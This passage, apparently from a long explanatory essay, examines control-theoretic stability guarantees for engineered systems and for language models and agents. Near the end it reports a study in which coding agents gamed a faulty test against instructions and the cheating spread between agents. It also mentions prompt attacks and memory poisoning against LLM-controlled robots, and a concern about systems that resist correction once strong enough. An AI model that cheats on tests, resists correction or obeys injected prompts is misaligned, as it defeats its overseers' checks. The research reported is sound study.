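| Method | Average margin, as share of fallback | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback throughout | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
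| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| E-values, general bounds on changes in risk | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| E-values, bounds tailored to the maze | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

Most of the saving came from the tailored bounds, which used the positions and shapes of the obstacles. With general bounds, the robot almost always used the fallback.

A 30% limit per step is weak protection over a whole mission. The robot can break the barrier condition without leaving the safe region, but Trakas and colleagues' bound on the probability of leaving reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, at the settings in the last row. Certifying a risk of 0.01% per step with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test steps without a larger shortfall, or 100 minutes at the maze robot's five steps per second.

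The simulated disturbances never exceeded the fallback margin, as the method assumes, so the experiments did not test what happens when that assumption is wrong. In Fisac and colleagues' test, the fan violated the corresponding assumption. Their monitor relies on the Gaussian process to describe the disturbance well. The e-value method needs no such model, but it requires a correct fallback and correct limits on how fast the risk can grow.

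### Actuators that cannot keep up

Gunter Stein's lecture *Respect the Unstable*, published in 2003, warns that a loop around an unstable plant is only locally stable, because real actuators have limits. For example, once the boat in the outward flow is more than 2 m away, the flow exceeds 1 m/s and no controller can bring the boat back, even when the current is zero.

An actuator's speed limit also introduces lag. If a sine-wave command requires three times the available speed, the actuator lags by about 58° and reaches about 42% of the commanded amplitude. This lag alone exceeds a 45° phase margin. A pilot who responds to a sluggish aircraft with larger stick movements increases the lag further.

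Stein discusses the Swedish Gripen fighter, which is unstable in pitch without its control system. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm in August 1993. In both accidents, the assumption that the control surfaces would follow their commands failed. The pilot's commands and the automatic stabilisation together demanded faster movement than the surfaces could deliver, and the aircraft's oscillations grew.

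The 1993 flight gave only seconds of warning, but the earlier crash had exposed the danger, and engineers had revised the control software afterwards. Swedish investigators found that the manufacturer and the buyer knew that large, rapid stick movements could cause such oscillations but had judged the risk too small to tell pilots about it.

### Adaptation that removes the margin

An adaptive controller changes its gains during operation to suit a plant that the designer knows only roughly. Early stability proofs for such controllers assumed the plant's equations had a known form and left out persistent disturbances. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985) tested these assumptions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

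Their controller assumes the plant 2/(s + 1), but the true plant also has the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which has little effect on slow signals. The controller adjusts a feedback gain k so that the output y follows a reference model. The ideal value of k is 1, and the true loop becomes unstable only when k reaches about 17, so a controller with k fixed at 1 would have a very large gain margin.

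Suppose the target is 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin(16.1t) acts on the output. The adaptation rule changes k at a rate of ey, where e is the tracking error. Both e and y contain the same oscillation, so their product has a positive average part that pushes k upwards. When averaged over the oscillation, k drifts from 0.65 to the edge of instability in about 80 seconds. With the fixed controller, the same disturbance would only make the output oscillate by about 0.53. A disturbance a tenth as large still drives the adaptive k to the edge of instability, but takes about 100 times as long. Therefore no graded bound on the output can hold for all time, however small the disturbance.

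Someone watching the output would notice the problem late, because the output's oscillation only doubles in the first 70 seconds, while k grows thirteenfold. Later adaptive designs prevent the drift by capping the gains, pulling them back towards nominal values or pausing adaptation when the error is small.

The X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, used an adaptive controller that kept its gain as high as it could without causing large oscillations. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance during the climb affected the controls of the third X-15. The pilot, Michael Adams, misread an instrument and let the aircraft turn away from its flight path, and it entered a spin at about Mach 5. Adams recovered at about 118,000 feet, but the controller then went into a sustained pitch oscillation and did not reduce its gain as the aircraft descended into denser air, where each movement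 of the control surfaces had a much stronger effect. The aircraft broke up at 65,000 feet, where the air is about twelve times as dense as at 118,000 feet, and Adams died.

The controller's designers had assumed that it would lower its gain whenever the surfaces became more effective, but the oscillation prevented this. Earlier warning signs included the electrical trouble and the drift in heading, but the control room had no heading display. Investigators attributed the initial loss of control to distraction, the misread instrument and possible vertigo, so the adaptive controller was only part of the cause.

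### Assumptions that published guarantees leave out

Researchers seldom state assumptions about actuator limits like those behind the Gripen accidents. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from their 104 papers and labelled them by subject. Assumptions about models made up 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Actuator limits, timing and human behaviour each made up less than 6%.

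Safety guarantees depended on assumptions about perception less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance did, although a missed obstacle can make a vehicle unsafe. Papers rarely stated what their guarantees required of a neural network, and those that did usually described properties set in training, such as a bounded Lipschitz constant. One paper gave a precise sensing assumption, that at most k of every m consecutive measurements are missing, which a computer can check during operation by counting.

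These figures describe what researchers report in papers, and engineers may check more in deployed systems. Li and colleagues note that page limits may explain some omissions and that their broad category for abstract models may include assumptions about sensors or networks. They ask researchers to state limits on sensor noise, delay and missing data, and to report how each guarantee changes as those limits loosen or tighten. They also recommend benchmarks that vary only the quality of sensing.

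## What language models and learned world models would need

Engineers can state most assumptions about a machine in metres, newtons or seconds. For a language model, a program trained to continue text, it is often unclear what the units would be. A graded guarantee that yields a usable number needs four things:

- a distance for the disturbance and another for the loss, in which a small number means a small departure;
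- a finite gain from one to the other, with a known value;
- a limit on the size of the disturbance;
- feedback, or some other effect, that makes errors fade.

The boat has all four, as long as a source such as a tide table gives the strongest current. The AI systems that come closest get most of the four from a conventional control loop.

### A language model that sets the target

Suppose a language model reads radio messages from the harbour and decides where the boat should wait. It outputs a target r, measured from the buoy, and an ordinary controller sets u = −(x − r). If the correct target is r* and the model's error is δ = r − r*, then for a fixed r* the boat settles within

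|δ| + max |w|

of the correct target. The model's error acts like a current, with a gain of 1.

Nothing so far limits δ, because the model could misread a message and output a target of 50 m. The designer can add a clamp, a line of code that replaces any target more than 0.2 m from the buoy with the nearest allowed one. In currents of up to 0.1 m/s, the boat then settles within 0.3 m of the buoy whatever the model outputs. If the correct target is always in the allowed range, δ is at most 0.4 m and the boat settles within 0.5 m of the correct target. Late answers and failed calls do not change these limits, because the target in use is always in the allowed range.

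Replacing the language model with a random number generator would leave the worst-case guarantee unchanged, because the clamp and the loop provide it. The model's skill affects only how well the boat usually does. The guarantee is enough to keep the boat off a rock 0.35 m from the buoy, but it does not ensure that the boat waits in the right place.

The model might also choose the strength k in u = −k(x − r). With k clamped between 0.5 and 2, the boat settles within 0.4 m of the buoy in the same current. Without a lower limit, the model could choose k = 0, which would switch off the control, or a negative k, which would drive the boat away. To choose the clamp, the designer has to know which values of k are stable.

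*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which a language model adjusts a fast control loop every few seconds or minutes. If the loop is ISS with respect to errors in its commands, and the commands are Lipschitz in the model's parameters, the state stays within a bound that grows with the model's error and with the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own proof of the assumptions. Other faults correspond to familiar control problems, since a slow answer is a delay, a failed call is a lost packet, and an answer chosen from a finite list is a rounded measurement.

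Their template limits the error only with some probability, so rare large errors will recur in a loop that runs all day. If 1% of answers are off by more than 0.05 m and the boat requests an answer every 20 seconds, it will get one that far off about every 33 minutes on average.

### What published systems prove

Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the language model gets closer to the actuators. In LLM4PLC, a language model writes code for industrial controllers, and conventional tools verify the code before it runs. In SayCan, a language model proposes a robot's next steps, and the system filters them using a learned estimate of what the robot can do. RT-2 outputs the robot's actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee.

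Du and Chan report almost no Lyapunov or ISS analyses among the systems they reviewed, most of which were published since 2021. Groups of cooperating agents use language models most heavily and have the least stability analysis. None of the benchmarks they discuss measures whether a loop stays stable when the language model makes errors. They do not claim to have covered everything, but the narrower surveys they draw on, such as those on driving and communication networks, point to the same gap.

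Language models and learned world models usually lack a limit on the disturbance. A language model may sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its output probabilities do not show its error rate. Du and Chan call bounding this error the most important open theoretical problem in the field. A clamp avoids the problem for a number with a known safe range, but nobody can clamp a paragraph of instructions that way.

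### Agents that change their own controller

The boat stays safe however quickly the model changes k within its limits, because the boat has only one state. With two or more states, switching between controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses loops in which an AI agent makes such changes during operation. It defines five levels of authority, the lowest of which has a fixed controller. Agents at higher levels may also adapt the controller's parameters, switch between controllers or tools, rearrange the software modules and, at the top level, change the goal.

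Each kind of change uses up part of a shared stability budget. Let γ be the rate at which a Lyapunov function falls while the agent changes nothing. The system is stable if

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂.

The first term covers gradual changes to the parameters, at a rate of at most ρ, and the second covers gradual changes to the goal and other design choices, at a rate of at most η. L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly these changes affect the Lyapunov function. The third term is the penalty for the total delay τ. In the last two terms, ν₁ and ν₂ are the largest factors by which the Lyapunov function can jump when the agent switches controllers or rearranges modules, and T₁ and T₂ are the average times between these events.

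For example, suppose γ is 0.5 per second, adaptation uses 0.1, each second of delay uses 0.02, a switch can double the Lyapunov function, and the agent makes no other changes.

| Total delay | Average time needed between switches |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.7 s |
| 5 s | 2.3 s |
| 10 s | 3.5 s |
| 15 s | 6.9 s |
| 20 s | no switching rate is certified |

An agent that takes longer to reason must therefore switch less often. In a simulation with two controllers and no delay, Eslami and Yu's condition required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable when the interval fell below about 1.2 seconds. The condition was only slightly conservative in this case, but the simulated plant had just two states and the simulation did not include a language model.

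Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for language models. For an agent that rewrites its own instructions, L₁ would have to limit the effect of every possible rewrite. They also set errors in interpreting language to zero and leave them to future work. They prove that the system returns to rest when there are no outside disturbances, so their theorem provides a stability margin but no gain.

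### When text feeds back into text

Many language-model systems have no conventional control loop underneath. An agent may repeatedly revise its own draft, which may or may not reduce its errors. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) represents each output as a point in a space of meanings and tracks the points over many rounds. The outputs converged on a small region with one kind of prompt and kept drifting with another.

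Some papers assume convergence and derive a bound from it. *AOI* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating agents, assumes in its proof that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor α < 1 and adds at most ε. The error then settles within ε/(1 − α), the same formula given earlier for imitation errors. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this limit ten times as large, so a bound based on a guessed α is also a guess. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses a similar formula for long conversations and calls the result "illustrative rather than universal".

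*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies ISS inside a language model. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal signals at each layer to push its answers towards a desired behaviour. The paper treats the layers as time steps and proves that common steering methods are ISS when the steering strength is within a suitable range. Under a mild condition, a constant disturbance leaves an error proportional to its size. However, the error is a difference between average internal signals, and the theorem does not relate it to the harm done by a particular answer.

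### Safety relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose proving the safety of advanced AI systems much as engineers prove properties of a plant. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not.

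They argue that tests alone can't provide enough confidence. A million miles of safe driving may be weak evidence of safety next year if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

A proof that relies on one exact world model might not hold if that model were slightly wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to be conservative. These requirements serve the same purpose as the uncertainty block in robust control. To get a graded guarantee, the verifier would have to repeat the proof for larger and larger model errors and report how much worse the worst outcome gets. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation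 are not easy to formalise, so the specification may be as hard to get right as the world model.

Engineers can also train a world model to predict the results of a robot's actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that accurate predictions do not ensure safe decisions, because a planner tends to pick actions that the model is too optimistic about. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks the action with the highest score, that score will be too high by 2.5 on average, even though the model has no average error across all the actions.

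### Correcting the safety value online

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the world model's recent errors to decide how far to trust it. Their robot summarises its camera images in a latent state, a compressed list of numbers. A learned safety value estimates, for each latent state, whether the robot can still avoid failure. At every step, the filter works as follows:

1. It compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one computed from the new image. The distance between them is the prediction error.
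2. From past errors it sets a radius that should cover the next error in a chosen share of steps. The radius tends to widen after a miss and shrink otherwise, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It predicts the result of the proposed action and searches within the radius around that prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
4. If this value is too low, a backup policy takes over.

In a simulated driving task, one region was slippery and made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. Existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. One of them checked for disagreement among several predictions, but the predictions were all wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the error when the car entered the region, and steered it away in time.

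They also simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Their filter had the fewest failures when the world model made only its ordinary errors. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, a rival filter had fewer failures but often left the task unfinished. In 480 runs, a real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With images two thirds of a second old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best rival.

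The accompanying theorem is much weaker than these results. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that this happens in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance of 11 percentage points for a ten-second run. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal state that the method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee. The filter becomes more conservative as the model's error grows, but no theorem limits the harm that error can cause.

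### Tiny changes that flip the output

An arbitrarily small change to an input near the border between two categories can switch a classifier's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier with more than one possible answer therefore cannot be Lipschitz. If the answer decides whether a car brakes, no finite gain can bound the change in braking by the size of the change in the input.

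The scores behind the answer can still have a finite gain. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L and the top score leads by a margin g, no input change smaller than g/(L√2) can alter the answer. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, this distance is about 0.35. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and it shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer with a large lead has one too.

Language models use attention, which compares words by multiplying the numbers that represent them. In a one-dimensional version, two earlier words have values a and −a, and the current word has value q. The output is a·tanh(aq), which changes a² times as fast as q near q = 0. Since a can be any number, no single Lipschitz constant covers every text. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers usually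 change the architecture to get a bound.

Keeping a language model's Lipschitz bound small has so far reduced its accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse and Hess (2025) trained a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but a bound that large rules out a large change in the output only when the input changes by far less than a computer's ordinary rounding errors.

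### Opponents who choose the disturbance

Robust control guarantees already hold against an opponent who can choose any disturbance up to a given size. Someone who controlled the current could not push the original boat farther than its bound allows. An attacker can send a language model any text, but most evidence about these models' errors comes from averages. If a model fails on one random input in 10,000, an attacker who finds such an input can use it every time. Brau and colleagues note that harmful small changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so tests with random noise will usually miss them.

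Du and Chan cite demonstrations in which attackers used prompts to make robots controlled by language models take unsafe physical actions, and others in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory. A clamp or safety filter on the robot's commands still works in these cases, as long as the attacker can't change the filter or its sensors.

### Raising the dose

Several experiments strengthen a perturbation in steps and record how a language model responds, as engineers do when tracing a degradation curve. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests using seven kinds of change, such as spelling errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. A model's collapse point is the first of five perturbation levels at which its accuracy falls below 80%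 of normal. The collapse points of the four older models tested depended on the kind of change, and all four models collapsed under conflicting instructions.

For most kinds of change, Golsefid measures severity by the share of characters that differ. By this measure, reversing "Do not open the valve" to "Do open the valve" has a size of 0.11, while rephrasing it as "Keep the valve closed" has a size of 0.48. The tests avoid this problem because Golsefid uses separate checks to keep the meaning intact, but a guarantee based on this distance would still treat the reversal as the smaller disturbance.

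Other studies find that the response depends on the type of change as well as its amount. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), adding more distracting sentences that contained numbers raised the average loss of accuracy from under 10% to 51.55% for the less robust models. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that the loss grew with the toxicity of the wording in only four of seven models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), padding a prompt reduced performance by up to 27.34%, while having a language model reword it did little harm. These figures are averages over chosen tests, whereas a gain has to hold in the worst case.

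In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents coding problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats that an agent saw.

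| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat raised the rate by 41 to 77 percentage points, and the next two added only 2 to 5 points each on average. These figures don't give a gain, because one cheat is the smallest possible input on this scale, and the experiment can't show whether a weaker influence would have had a proportionally weaker effect. The count also leaves out whether an acceptance was later reversed, which affected the result. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying of the same cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

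In all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test and did not cheat. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents. Without warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, the final share was 12%, so the warnings worked as feedback that limited the error. No agent cheated on the second problem, so the spread also depended on the task.

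### Whether control theory transfers to alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research relies too much on observations of particular models and needs formal control theory. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society. Each layer would have its own controller and would give the next layer a guaranteed gain or a limit on its behaviour, like the component contracts in an earlier section.

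Perrier's worked example assumes that a safety score is a known linear function of the model's weights plus random noise, so that standard optimal control applies. Perrier presents this as a toy model. In a real language model the relation is nonlinear and largely unknown, and a guarantee would need a bound on how far it departs from the linear one. Perrier argues that control theory can still help to estimate uncertainty where a layer is hard to formalise.

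In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) want general definitions of stability and robustness for AI, but think it is difficult to transfer them directly from control theory. Control theory usually starts from explicit equations, while a neural network represents its behaviour implicitly, in what it has learned from data. They therefore propose redefining the concepts for different classes of AI systems.

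*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* compares keeping an AI system aligned during recursive self-improvement (RSI) to flying a rocket to Mars. No launch angle is accurate enough to hit the planet without later corrections, but a rocket that corrects its course does not need a perfect launch. Developers would start with a reasonably aligned system, test it after each round of improvement and correct any drift. They could pause between rounds so that delays in feedback do not destabilise the process.

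Commenters replied that nobody knows the dynamics of self-improvement, and one called control theory "a framework at best". Another objected that alignment has neither a clear target nor a reliable sensor. If developers had both, the commenter argued, they could adjust the weights directly without control theory. But developers who measure and adjust the weights after every round are already using feedback, so the objection gives more reason to doubt that a reliable sensor exists than to doubt the method.

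The objection about the sensor is serious because, as with the boat, a controller cannot correct errors in its own sensor. If alignment tests consistently miss one kind of bad behaviour, correcting the system until it passes them can leave that behaviour in place. The essay accepts that developers need better sensors and proposes combining many, including behavioural tests and inspection of the model's internal signals. That would help only if the sensors do not all miss the same thing.

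A third commenter disputed the starting point, arguing that pessimists mainly fear that the first system will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. The growth of small deviations is not their main concern. A guarantee that holds only near the target would not cover such a system, and once the system could resist, the developers' corrections might no longer work as the controller's design requires.
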